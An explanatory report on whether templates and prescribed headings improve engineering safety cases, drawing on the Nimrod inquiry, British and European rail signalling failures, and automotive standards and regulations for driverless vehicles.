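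A different format might not have saved the Nimrod safety case. According to Haddon-Cave, a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying fatally undermined the work. Engineers who believed this would have had little reason to search for new dangers under any format, and could have written a free-form argument that leaned heavily on the aircraft's record. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the work became a search for old design documents that would show the aircraft was safe.

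Outsourcing kept the safety case's writers away from the people who could have corrected them. Aircrew could have told them that the hot-air pipe was used in flight, if somebody had asked. Review was so weak that obvious warnings had no effect. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, the duct from the hot-air pipe to the cooling system ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called this a missed "wake-up call".

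The ministry was also short of money and distracted. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a 3% budget cut between 2000 and 2003, on top of assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year. The organisation that looked after military equipment had a target of cutting its costs by 20%, and Human Factors 101 reports that it had more than 900 cost-saving initiatives. The Nimrod project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision.

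If the ministry had used a stricter template that nobody could submit while any hazard was open, BAE Systems would have had to finish its assessment or make up a rating. The project team later filled in the blank for H73 and got it wrong, which suggests that a rating would not have helped much. Until then, readers could at least see from the blank that nobody had finished assessing the hazard.

An argument template with good acceptance criteria might have done more. It could have included this branch:

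> Claim: fuel cannot reach a hot surface in {bay}.  
> Evidence required: an inspection of the bay on an aircraft in service, and records of fuel leaks over the past five years.  
> Acceptance criteria: someone who maintains the aircraft inspects the bay. The developer explains any difference between the expected and recorded number of leaks.

With the template, the engineers would have had to compare their estimate of one leak in a million flying hours with records of a leak every fortnight. An inspector looking into the bay might have noticed the missing insulation and the lack of fire protection. The template's writers would have had to think of fuel reaching hot pipes, but Haddon-Cave considered that risk obvious. The template would still have failed if the developer had invented an explanation for the leaks and nobody had read it.

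The format is therefore only slightly to blame. A familiar layout probably made it easier to treat the work as routine, which is one of the traps Kelly described. But the hazard list made the unfinished work easy to see, and a long free-form argument could have hidden it better. The Nimrod case is weak evidence against templates, and much stronger evidence that a regulator can't rely on any format if its reviewers don't read what they receive. It is also a single case, and we can't compare it with a safety case the same people wrote in another format for a similar aircraft.

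### What the Ministry of Defence does now

The ministry no longer has a single position on templates. Its aviation regulator refuses to publish one, but its procedure for buying equipment includes one.

The ministry set up the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010, after Haddon-Cave's report. The authority's manual contains no example or template that someone could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". One reason it gives is the variety of military flying. Airlines operate in stable, well-understood conditions, but military aircraft of the same type may have different equipment and do very different jobs. This is similar to Wilkinson's argument about oil platforms.

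The manual does contain worked examples, including an argument that aircrew are competent because they have qualified for their tasks, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are regularly assessed. Flying logbooks are part of the evidence that aircrew stay in practice. But a logbook helps only if it is up to date, so the safety case also needs evidence that supervisors check the logbooks every month.

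A form with a box for "aircrew logbooks" would probably miss this second step. The authority wants safety cases to include activities as well as documents, because records can still look neat after the process meant to keep them accurate has stopped. It also labels its main example "not intended as a template", presumably because it expects people to copy the example.

Refusing to provide a template has not ensured good arguments. The authority found that safety cases were too often collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to a claim. In audits, it also found that people did not properly understand what a robust safety case was. A research project completed for the authority in 2016 recommended a clearer definition, and the manual is partly a response to that.

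The equipment procedure, ASEMS, ends with a list of typical contents for a safety case report, which it calls a template. The list covers progress since the last report, outstanding actions and who is responsible for them, and information for the people who will operate the equipment. If the project has an independent safety auditor, the list also includes a place for the auditor's own report, so a reader can see the auditor's opinion without relying on the project team's summary.

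Some of the rules around the template would have been relevant to the Nimrod. For older equipment with no safety case, the team has to consider how people use it now, its accident and defect records, and even anecdotes. A team that rejects independent advice has to justify this in writing, and someone more senior has to endorse repeated rejections. The ministry also treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, which gives an honest author an alternative to leaving a hazard open or calling it tolerable.

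Teams working on ships, aircraft and other large or complex systems must also use the Safety Case Maturity Tool. The ministry built it around a generic model of an "ideal" safety case, drawn from good practice in several fields. A team compares its report with the model, identifies gaps, and sends the result to a central office, which puts it on a dashboard. The team uses the tool again in periodic reviews, but doesn't have to rewrite an existing safety case to match the model.

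The tool is in effect a template for assessing safety cases. It lets the ministry compare a warship's safety case with a helicopter's, although the two have different structures. But it compares how complete the safety cases are, and a report could closely match the ideal while containing a false statement about fire protection. Teams may also start writing to match the ideal once senior officials can see their results on a dashboard. The procedure includes no figures on whether the tool has improved safety cases or reduced accidents.

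Problems seem to have continued long after the Nimrod report. The Ministry of Defence's leaflet *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) describes a review that followed another fatal accident and found possible shortcomings in how some project teams managed safety, including unsuitable tools and processes. The ministry still let teams choose their own methods but expected them to justify the choice in the safety case report. This leaves the decision with people who know the equipment, though they may sometimes choose badly.

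### What an experiment would have to compare

An accident inquiry can show how one safety case went wrong, but only a comparison can show whether people think less when they have a template. In 2020, Habli and colleagues looked at the research on safety cases and found very little that tested whether safety cases work. One of the main sources, a 2017 NASA study by Rinehart and colleagues, identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases, such as organising information better than conventional methods do. Its evidence came entirely from published literature and interviews, so it mostly shows what engineers believe.

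Argument patterns have the same problem. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of anyone reusing them, especially between organisations. They think the main reason is that few people publish their experiences. Companies may therefore reuse patterns much more than published reports show, with good or bad results.

Researchers also tend to demonstrate a new method on an example they chose themselves. Habli and colleagues say such an example can explain the method but can't show that it works elsewhere. This limit applies to most of the insulin pump examples that support argument templates, and to the examples that accompany prompts for objections.

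They doubt that it makes sense to test safety cases against doing nothing, since writing one always has some effect. They would rather compare rival explanations of that effect. For templates, one explanation is that engineers don't have to work out a structure, so they have more time to examine the product. The other is that engineers come to understand the product by working out the structure, so a template leaves them with a better document but less knowledge of the product.

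A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these two possibilities. Researchers could give engineers the design of a lift with 20 hidden dangers, ten of them covered by a template. Some engineers would get the template, some a list of headings, and some a blank page. If the template frees up time, the engineers who use it should find more of the dangers it covers and at least as many of the others. If it replaces thinking, they should do well on the ten it covers and worse than the other groups on the other ten. Counting only the total would hide this difference, because a gain on one set could cancel out a loss on the other.

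The researchers could also tell half of each group that the lift had run for 30 years without an accident. This would test whether believing a system is safe because of its record, which hurt the Nimrod safety case, does more damage when people have a form to complete. They could then interview the engineers without their documents to see who understood the lift. Reviewers who didn't know the purpose of the study could look for reasoning errors in the submissions. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues published a classification of such errors, which Habli and colleagues list among the methods for reviewing safety cases.

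An afternoon's experiment would still leave out much of what matters in a real project, such as a budget to protect and a customer waiting for a signature. Habli and colleagues therefore stress the setting in which people write a safety case, including how complex and new the system is and how independent the safety engineers are from the designers. Running a real project twice, once with a template and once without, would cost more than most companies would pay.

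The answer may also differ between products. Habli and colleagues discuss a model called the McDermid Square, in which a safety case needs more argument and evidence as the problem and its solution become less familiar. They offer two hypotheses to test, both from aviation. A clearer and more rigorous argument might make very little difference to safety for conventional software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes, but it might reduce the number of dangerous events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground by itself.

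If they are right, an experiment on a familiar product, such as a lift, could make templates look harmless simply because the argument matters less there. It would tell a regulator little about a new product, such as a driverless car. An experiment on a new product would be more informative but harder to run, since nobody could write a good template or be sure of having listed all the dangers.

Habli and colleagues suggest following real projects over time as a more practical option. In their example, researchers would compare three ways of showing that aircraft software is safe: a safety case in diagrams, a detailed hazard log, and the records that the civil aviation software standard requires. They would use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers understood the software better, then count safety events over five years of operation. A regulator could add a fourth group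 that used a template. The safety data would take years to collect, but the earlier results on engineers' understanding would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### When software completes the template

A language model can now fill in most of a safety case template in minutes and at almost no cost. It can choose a pattern, insert the product's name, and write a fluent explanation of why the evidence supports each claim. This changes what a regulator can infer from a completed template.

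Suppose 100 companies submit safety cases and 50 of them have investigated their products properly. Those 50 all complete the template convincingly, and so do ten of the others, whose staff can write a convincing argument without having done the work. A reviewer who reads a convincing submission can then be about 83% confident that the company did the work, because 50 of the 60 convincing submissions come from careful companies. If software lets all the careless companies write convincing submissions too, the figure falls to 50%, the same as before the reviewer read the submission.

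The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. A convincing document is a sign of effort only while it is harder for careless companies to produce than for careful ones. This sign was already unreliable when safety cases took years to write, as the Nimrod shows. Software makes the same false reassurance easier to produce, and removes some of the delays and untidy gaps that might have made a reviewer suspicious.

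Blanks also become less informative when software fills in the template. An engineer who doesn't know how to classify a fire hazard may leave the field empty, but software instructed to complete every field will probably enter something. Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting "not yet known" as an answer rather than returning the submission as incomplete. They would then need a rule about which unknowns may remain when a product goes into service.

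Automatic completion affects some parts of a template more than others. A box for the date of the last inspection remains almost as useful, because an official can check the date. The written explanations that Wassyng and colleagues would require become less useful, because a language model can explain why nearly any evidence meets the acceptance criteria. The criteria themselves are affected less when they require something to happen outside the document, such as 500 trials of a door or an inspection of an aircraft's bay.

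A language model can also write free-form arguments, so none of this is a reason to prefer them. In either format, a company that has software do the writing may lose what its engineers would have learned by doing it, or it may use the time saved to inspect more equipment. The outcome probably depends on whether the regulator checks the inspections or only the text.

Software could also help reviewers, and templates would make this easier. If every developer makes the same claim about fuel leaks, a regulator can use software to find the claims that conflict with the repair records. With those records, software could have found the conflict between one leak in a million hours and one leak a fortnight very quickly. It could also have counted the Nimrod's open hazards before the handover meeting. It would not have found gaps in the insulation that nobody had written down.

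Regulators can recover some of the lost information by questioning the people who sign a safety case. An engineer who understands the argument can explain which evidence would change the conclusion and which hazards are still worrying. A few such questions would have revealed that the representatives who approved the Nimrod's safety case had not read it. These conversations take experts' time, so a regulator that adopts templates to save on reviewing may have to give up some of the savings.

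## Whether prescribed headings secure a sound argument: rail

European railway engineers have written safety cases under much the same headings for more than twenty years. The headings come from EN 50129, the standard for signalling electronics, and help railways in one country reuse safety work from another. British train operators also had to write safety cases to a required list of contents between 1994 and 2006, but witnesses told a public inquiry that operators often wrote them just to satisfy the regulations.

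### The six parts of a signalling safety case

An axle counter detects trains by counting the axles that enter and leave a stretch of track. If fewer have left than entered, the signalling treats the track as occupied. Under EN 50129, the manufacturer writes the device's safety case in six parts.

| Part | What the manufacturer covers | For the axle counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of the system | What the safety case applies to, down to the version | The sensors, the counting unit and version 3 of its software |
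| 2. Quality management report | How the company limited human error in its work | Who reviewed the drawings and the code |
| 3. Safety management report | How the company looked for hazards and dealt with them | The hazard log, with an entry for a missed axle |
| 4. Technical safety report | Why the design is safe, with the technical evidence | What the counter does when a sensor fails |
| 5. Related safety cases | Other safety cases that this one relies on | The safety case for the data link to the signals |
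| 6. Conclusion | Whether the system is safe enough, and on what conditions | Safe for trains with wheels above a certain size |

Most of the argument goes in part 4. After an introduction, the manufacturer explains how the equipment works when nothing is broken, what happens when something breaks, and how it withstands heat, vibration or electrical interference. The next section lists the conditions that users must meet, and the last reports on trials in service.

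These headings come with detailed rules. For example, designers must look for any single failure that could make the system dangerous and guard against it. The European electrical standards body, CENELEC (2009), also publishes guidance on preparing the safety case and on the independent assessor's tasks. Signalling engineers therefore work with both headings and review criteria, but they still write the argument themselves.

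### Accepting a product once

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the standard's three categories of safety case. A generic product safety case covers a device, such as an axle counter, wherever a railway might install it. A generic application safety case covers a type of system built from several products, such as an automatic level crossing. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the crossing in a particular village, and deals separately with its design and its physical construction.

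The assessor of the village crossing can rely on the manufacturer's safety case for the axle counter, instead of examining its circuits again, and check that the crossing meets the case's conditions. For example, if the counter is safe only for wheels above a certain size, someone has to find out whether small maintenance trolleys use the line.

The same division lets a railway accept a product that another country has already assessed. According to the latest edition of the standard, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), this acceptance is meant for generic products and applications, not single installations. National committees in 34 countries must adopt the standard. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, lets applicants refer to an existing generic safety case instead of repeating the work. It also gives them a structure for their project's safety case. Its checklist used to say that applicants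 "shall" follow this structure and now says "should".

Railways reuse each other's work. When Britain installed a new European signalling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales, it relied partly on product approvals from elsewhere in Europe and put the differences through its own full approval process. This reuse is the best evidence that required headings make safety cases comparable. Because the headings are fixed, an assessor in Dublin knows where to find a Spanish manufacturer's conditions of use.

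The headings are only part of the explanation, however. Railway engineers also share a scale, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, for how reliably a system must perform a safety function. For the computer that controls trains on the Cambrian lines, SIL 4 meant no more than about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. SIL 2 means the same in Madrid as in Dublin, whichever heading it appears under, so it works more like an acceptance criterion than a heading. Reusing a safety case is also easier than comparing two. The Dublin assessor has to decide whether one axle counter suits one railway, and may never need to judge whether a rival's argument is better.

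### The British operators' safety cases

When Britain privatised its railways in 1994, companies that ran trains, stations or track needed safety cases. Unlike signalling safety cases, which cover equipment, these covered how the company managed safety. The schedule to the 1994 regulations, *Particulars to be included in a safety case*, lists 17 items. The company had to demonstrate that its arrangements for some items, such as staff competence and accident investigation, were adequate, but it only had to describe its arrangements for others, such as emergencies. The regulations defined a safety case as a document containing the required particulars, so a company could meet the definition without making an overall argument that its railway was safe.

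On 5 October 1999, two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases for oil platforms after Piper Alpha, led the inquiry. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave groups the inquiry's criticisms of railway safety cases into four: they contained too much bureaucratic detail, operators relied on outsiders to write them, operators produced them mainly to comply with the regulations, and auditors checked the process but not the substance.

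Two of these problems arose in areas that the 1994 list covered. Companies had to describe how they consulted employees about safety, yet the inquiry heard that managers often failed to involve staff in the safety case itself. In a report commissioned by Cullen, the consultancy Entec said that employees who helped produce a safety case would be more committed to its arguments. Senior executives told the inquiry that the value of their employees' contributions had surprised them.

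Companies also had to show that they had adequate arrangements for audits. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An operator could have answered the item on audits in full, with a schedule and a list of auditors, and still have had audits with the faults Holden described.

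Cullen wanted the documents to be shorter. He thought a safety case could refer to the methods a company had used to assess its risks and say where to find the details. That would leave more room for the argument, but it would not ensure that the company had one.

The inquiry shows that a regulator can ask about the right subject, receive a complete answer, and still learn little about whether the company does the work well. Its evidence came from witnesses, not from a comparison of safety cases in different formats, so it can't show that operators would have thought harder without the list.

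The government revised the regulations in 2000, before Cullen had finished. Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000*, nobody could open a track to trains until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted the track controller's safety case. The new list required more reasoning. For instance, companies had to state the assumptions behind their risk assessments and say when they would make planned improvements.

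### Why Britain replaced them in 2006

The official reasons for ending this system were mostly unrelated to its required headings. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) explains that Britain had to implement an EU directive on railway safety, which was meant to help create a single European market for rail transport. Each main-line company had to set up a safety management system and get the regulator's approval for it. One part of a train operator's certificate was valid across the EU.

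The department also wanted to cut bureaucracy. It expected inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases and more time checking on site whether companies controlled their risks. This would have addressed one of the complaints from Ladbroke Grove. But the department did not say that safety cases had failed, and in its impact assessment it described the old and new systems as broadly comparable in intention and effect. Officials could not estimate how many accidents the change would prevent. They were also unsure whether it would save money. Over ten years, a typical train operator might save £81,000 or spend an extra £50,000.

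The new certificates lasted at most five years, and the regulator could revoke them. Under the old system, the regulator accepted a safety case once and had no power to withdraw its acceptance, and the company reviewed the case every three years. Companies had also needed the regulator's agreement before making important changes, but under the new system they only had to notify the regulator.

The 2006 regulations still prescribe contents by listing the basic elements of a safety management system, and a company could presumably describe those as mechanically as it had described its audits. The change also left EN 50129 in place, so suppliers continued to write safety cases for signalling equipment.

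### The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without receiving any of its seven temporary speed restrictions. The restrictions were meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. One train passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, but there was no accident. The first three drivers reported nothing unusual, but the fourth reported a fault with the speed display in the cab.

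The line has no conventional signals beside the track. A control computer sends each train its speed limits by radio. At the time, this computer lost all temporary speed restrictions whenever it restarted, and a second system, GEST, was supposed to resend them. After a restart on the evening of 19 October, GEST did not resend them, probably because of a corrupted database.

GEST met only SIL 2, but the speed limits needed SIL 4. To compensate, its designer, Ansaldo STS, had signallers compare the restrictions on GEST's screen with a printed list after each restart, before letting trains run. That night the screen showed every restriction in place. The same software sent the restrictions to the control computer and updated the screen, so when it failed, the screen kept showing the old information.

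The safety argument therefore depended on the screen being independent of the upload. RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements explicitly required this. The company's hazard analysis included a similar requirement, that the data on the screen always match the data from the control computer. Ansaldo STS linked this requirement to test 27, but the test could not show that the requirement was met. A reviewer reading the documents would still have found a hazard, a requirement and a test where they were expected.

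GEST had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo STS included a safety report on GEST in the generic application safety case for the control centre. That report relied on a comparison with the version of GEST for a French high-speed line. It said that version met the safety requirements but did not mention that the French system was still in development.

A later change to the French system would have prevented the Welsh failure. French signallers had no GEST screen, so after every restart they would have had to ask track maintenance staff to check the restrictions. To avoid this, engineers changed the control computer to keep the restrictions through a restart. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, even after the new signalling went into service, but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking the screen.

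### What the assessors caught

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, had not seen a full independent assessment of the right version of GEST, and it raised this as an observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway company, SNCF, had not required one, and instead sent SNCF's review of a document about the entire French system. SNCF had raised five issues about GEST, all since closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed its observation. The French system had not yet gone into service, and engineers changed its control computer after SNCF's review.

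Other reviewers missed the problem too. Network Rail, which owns the line, countersigned the safety report on GEST, and its review panel had to approve the safety case. RAIB thinks Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine GEST's requirements rigorously enough. The body that assessed the signalling against European technical rules did not have to study GEST in detail, because those rules did not cover it.

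The standard structure did help at first. Lloyd's Register Rail could ask for the missing assessment because it knew what documents to expect. If every supplier had organised its safety work differently, the gap would have been harder to see. But the assessor then had to judge whether SNCF's review did the same job as the missing document, and it could not tell that from the headings.

RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or something equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaws in the software. The failure was therefore partly due to people departing from the standard, which makes it weaker evidence against required headings. Hitachi STS, which Ansaldo STS is now part of, says a product safety case was not possible because GEST used commercially available hardware and software. Even if that is right, the safety report should have made the departure clear so that Network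 Rail could decide whether the substitute was good enough.

A product safety case could also have contained the same mistake, if its authors had believed that the signallers' check was independent. An argument pattern for human checks might have made them examine that belief:

> Claim: {function} reaches SIL 4, although {component} reaches only SIL 2.  
> Strategy: {person} checks the result before trains run.  
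> Claim: no single failure can both cause an error and hide it from {person}.  
> Evidence required: a trace of the data from its source to what {person} sees.

To complete the last line, Ansaldo STS would have had to trace the data through the software, and would probably have found that both functions relied on the same component. Its engineers could still have drawn the data path from memory and got it wrong, but a reviewer would at least have known which drawing to ask for.

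The prescribed headings would not have solved the problem of the French evidence. Part 5 of a signalling safety case lists the other safety cases it relies on, but its author can only describe them as they are at the time of writing. Someone in Wales needed to keep following the French project after the approvals were finished, and ask why its engineers had changed the memory.

Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, says its assessors now check that designers have identified and written down the assumptions on which a system's safety depends. RAIB also recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software, which would include tracing the safety evidence throughout a project's life. Stewart (2023), of the rail regulator, told RAIB that this recommendation was closed. Closure means that the regulator plans no further action, and is not evidence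 that the procedure would catch another case like GEST.

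## Whether a template can keep up with a changing technology: road vehicles

The vehicle electronics standard ISO 26262 appeared in 2011, when every car on sale needed a driver. Some cities now have driverless taxis. Researchers have tried to turn ISO 26262 into a complete argument, while a newer standard, UL 4600, lists topics for developers of driverless vehicles to address and leaves the argument to them. Regulators have recently begun to ask for safety cases too, mostly without prescribing the argument.

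### The argument missing from ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires a safety case for any electronic system whose malfunction could create an unreasonable risk. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, point out that all compliant systems share the same basic argument. The company identifies the ways a malfunction could hurt someone and sets a safety goal for each. It then designs measures to meet the goals and breaks them down into requirements for the electronics and the individual parts. The standard lists the documents a company must produce at each level, such as test reports, but never sets out the argument that connects them.

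Companies therefore often compile a safety case by gathering the documents. Birch and colleagues, most of whom worked in the car industry, had seen many safety cases that concentrated on the development process. The worst were bulky and did little more than restate the standard's requirements. Such a safety case shows that the company did the prescribed work, but not that the car is safe. Assessors had to interview engineers to find out why a design was safe, because nobody had written the reasons down.

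This impression dates from the standard's first two years, when few people knew how to apply it. But *Managing an ISO 26262 Safety Case* (2016) repeats one of the complaints, that the standard gives no practical guidance on developing a safety case or evaluating its argument.

An example from Birch and colleagues shows what goes missing. An electric car is moving slowly among pedestrians when a fault makes it accelerate. The standard grades this hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises, and how hard the harm is to avoid, which gives level B, the second lowest of four. The safety goal is that the car must not exceed the acceleration the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. To achieve this, the car has two pedal sensors, checks its own power output, and limits the motor if the readings disagree.

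The manufacturer could test the car, show that it meets the goal, and file the report, but an assessor would still need to know why 1.5 m/s² is low enough. At that rate, a car gains 5.4 km/h in one second and travels 75 centimetres further than the driver intended. Birch and colleagues argue that the driver could still stop before hitting anyone. That depends on the driver's reactions, the brakes, and how close the pedestrians are, none of which appears in a report on the car's acceleration.

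A regulator could easily write the argument that all compliant cars share, but Birch and colleagues think most of the effort should go into the reasons that differ between products. A template could only leave a blank for those reasons, such as why 1.5 is low enough.

### Rebuilding ISO 26262 as a template

Chowdhury's thesis on deriving templates from standards grew out of work at McMaster University and Toyota. *Principles for Systematic Development of an Assurance Case Template from ISO 26262*, by Chowdhury, Lin and colleagues, describes the main step, called "Flip-It". The standard lists tasks in the order a company performs them: define the system, plan the safety work, analyse the hazards, and design the safety measures. An argument runs the other way, because each result depends on the earlier ones. Flip-It therefore turns each task into a claim and reverses the order, so that the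 claim about the safety measures rests on one about the safety goals, which rests on one about the plan, and so on.

This step applies to 218 of the 349 core requirements. When a result depends on several tasks, the template puts their claims side by side. For example, the hazard level is correct only if the company has correctly estimated severity, exposure and controllability. Chowdhury and colleagues had found no requirement they could not include.

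Reversing the tasks makes the structure clear, but many of the claims are still about process. "Safety plan exists" is true of any company with a plan, even if the plan is bad. Part of the template for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, has six claims that the developer has "adequately" described something, including the conditions in which the system operates. A developer could describe icy roads very well and still sell a car that brakes too late on ice.

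The standard also supplies few acceptance criteria. Chowdhury and colleagues could apply their principle for extracting such criteria to only about 5% of its 519 requirements. Another of their principles strengthens the argument where a claim depends on a complete list of hazards. It requires the developer to argue that the search for hazards was thorough, that its results make further hazards unlikely, and that the people who did it were qualified. This principle applies to just 1% of the requirements, but Chowdhury and colleagues consider its effect large.

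A template built from a standard also covers only what the standard covers. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driverless car can hit someone while every part works as designed, for instance because it mistakes a person lying in the road for a shadow. MISRA, a motor industry body, published guidelines for safety arguments in 2019, eight years after the standard appeared. According to MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), those guidelines covered only ISO 26262. MISRA published an argument for hazards that arise without a malfunction in 2020, and in 2024 it was still trying to establish what a safety argument for highly automated vehicles would need.

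### UL 4600's list of topics and pitfalls

UL, an American standards organisation, published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, in April 2020. Under the standard, a developer writes its own safety case, which must address a long list of prompts, including known mistakes that the standard calls pitfalls. An independent assessor checks that it does. The standard doesn't prescribe an argument or set a pass mark for driving.

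Each entry starts with something the safety case must show, followed by prompts of different strengths. This invented entry works in the same way:

> The safety case shows that the vehicle detects people who may enter its path. Explaining how it detects them is mandatory. Covering people who are partly hidden, lying down or using wheelchairs is required, and covering people in costumes or carrying large objects is highly recommended. Including results from other developers' vehicles is recommended. One pitfall is that images collected in one city may not represent people elsewhere.

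The developer can't omit a mandatory prompt. It can depart from a required prompt only if the prompt makes no sense for the vehicle, and it must record why. For example, the developer of a truck for a sealed mine tunnel might explain that nobody can enter the tunnel while the truck is running. The developer has more freedom to depart from a highly recommended prompt but must still give a reason, and it can ignore a recommended prompt without comment.

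An assessor can therefore find every important departure and ask about it. In the mine, the assessor might ask how a mechanic reaches a broken-down truck. Such questions are much like the prompts for defeaters that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote, and developers could copy their answers just as easily.

The list is also fairly easy to extend. Anyone can propose a change, and a panel with members from industry, government and other groups votes on it. UL published new editions in 2022 and 2023, and the 2023 edition added material on driverless trucks. Each developer has to answer a new prompt somewhere in its safety case, but can often leave the rest of the argument as it is. A new branch in an argument template, however, may change what the claims above it need to show. But lists tend to grow, and a developer faced with hundreds of prompts may start answering them mechanically.

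UL 4600 also requires developers to keep measuring whether their claims remain true on the road. Such measurements can reveal a problem before anyone has added it to the standard. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two possible measures, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The results are on GlobalAutoRegs, a register of documents on vehicle rules. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both are useful warning signs, but the records came from human drivers, and driverless cars may crash in other ways. For example, the distance to the vehicle ahead would not reveal a person lying in the road.

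### What regulators required in late 2026

In most of Europe and in Japan, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead. The table shows how this difference affects driverless cars.

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Form of the safety case | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June, not yet in force | Claims, arguments and evidence, with no fixed argument | The national approval authority |
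| EU type-approval rules | In force, amended in March | A fixed information form, with documents that support the manufacturer's safety concept | An approval authority or its technical service |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Not fixed by the Act | The Secretary of State decides whether to authorise the vehicle |
| US federal policy | No federal safety rule for driverless systems | None required | Nobody at federal level |

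The UN's vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules with the same technical basis. The first, Regulation No. 185, binds the countries that apply it, and those countries recognise each other's approvals (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The second is a global technical regulation for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country in that group decides whether to use it. News reports in June described the rules as adopted, but countries can still block Regulation No. 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations notice, 2026).

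Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft had no numerical thresholds. For example, the draft stated that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and left the manufacturer to argue that this was true. Authorities could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

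A country that recognises another's approval depends on how well the other country's officials judged the safety case. The UN has tried to make officials' judgements more consistent without writing a template. A guidance document from November 2026 covers the structure of the safety case, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft as adding explanations and examples but no new obligations. Countries also set up a workshop to discuss how they apply the rules. The United Kingdom found that some requirements had no matching instructions for assessors, and that some instructions had no matching requirement.

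The EU's template is closer to a data form. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the manufacturer supplies it in triplicate, with drawings on A4 paper. The section on the safety concept starts with a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks, followed by headings for topics such as how the vehicle handles failures. Every applicant will make that statement, so officials learn nothing from it and have to judge the supporting documents, for which the regulation also provides criteria.

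The rules cover vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas, and automated valet parking. The 2022 rules allowed only small series. In March 2026, an amendment removed the limit on how many valet-parking vehicles a manufacturer could have approved, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. Law firms expect the EU to adopt the UN regulation as well.

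That would bring in a different standard of safety. Under the 2022 rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable situation, including vehicles whose drivers are drunk or looking at their phones. A driverless car that crashed as often as ordinary traffic might pass that test and fail the UN's, so a manufacturer could not reuse the top claim of its safety case without changing it.

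Britain's Act resembles the UN rules more closely. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves most of the detail to later regulations, which could still include a template. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

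The United States has moved least towards a required safety case. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which suits a brake test better than a judgement about an argument. Sidley thought the UN text would almost certainly not be copied into US rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is instead updating its voluntary guidance. In July 2026 it listed a chapter on safety cases as one possibility and gave the public a year to comment.

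NHTSA has also been trying to remove old rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a request for comments on "vestigial" standards that may no longer serve a meaningful safety purpose. The claims in an argument template could likewise outlast the technology they were written for.

### Cars driven by a single AI model

Many driverless cars have separate software for detecting objects and for planning a path around them. In newer "end-to-end" systems, one AI model does the whole job. In a paper to the UN working group in October 2026, Japan said these systems can respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps. It also warned that investigators may struggle to see why such a system made a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the cause of an accident.

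Suppose a regulator had published an argument template with separate claims that the car detects cyclists and that it plans a safe path around them. The developer of an end-to-end system might be unable to support each claim separately, because the model may have no point at which detection ends and planning begins. The developer would then have to replace much of the template. The EU's information form would cause less trouble, but a developer could answer its question about the main functions and how they fit together by saying that there is one neural network, which would be accurate but unhelpful.

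The car would still have to drive as safely as a careful human, and a prompt about people in wheelchairs would still apply. The evidence would have to change, probably towards more testing of the whole car. This change in technology therefore affects required outcomes and prompts less than it affects a detailed argument, although they give a developer less help with the new evidence.

The UN group has not yet decided what to change. Japan proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing possible requirements, and only then amending the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the mandate, the group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029.

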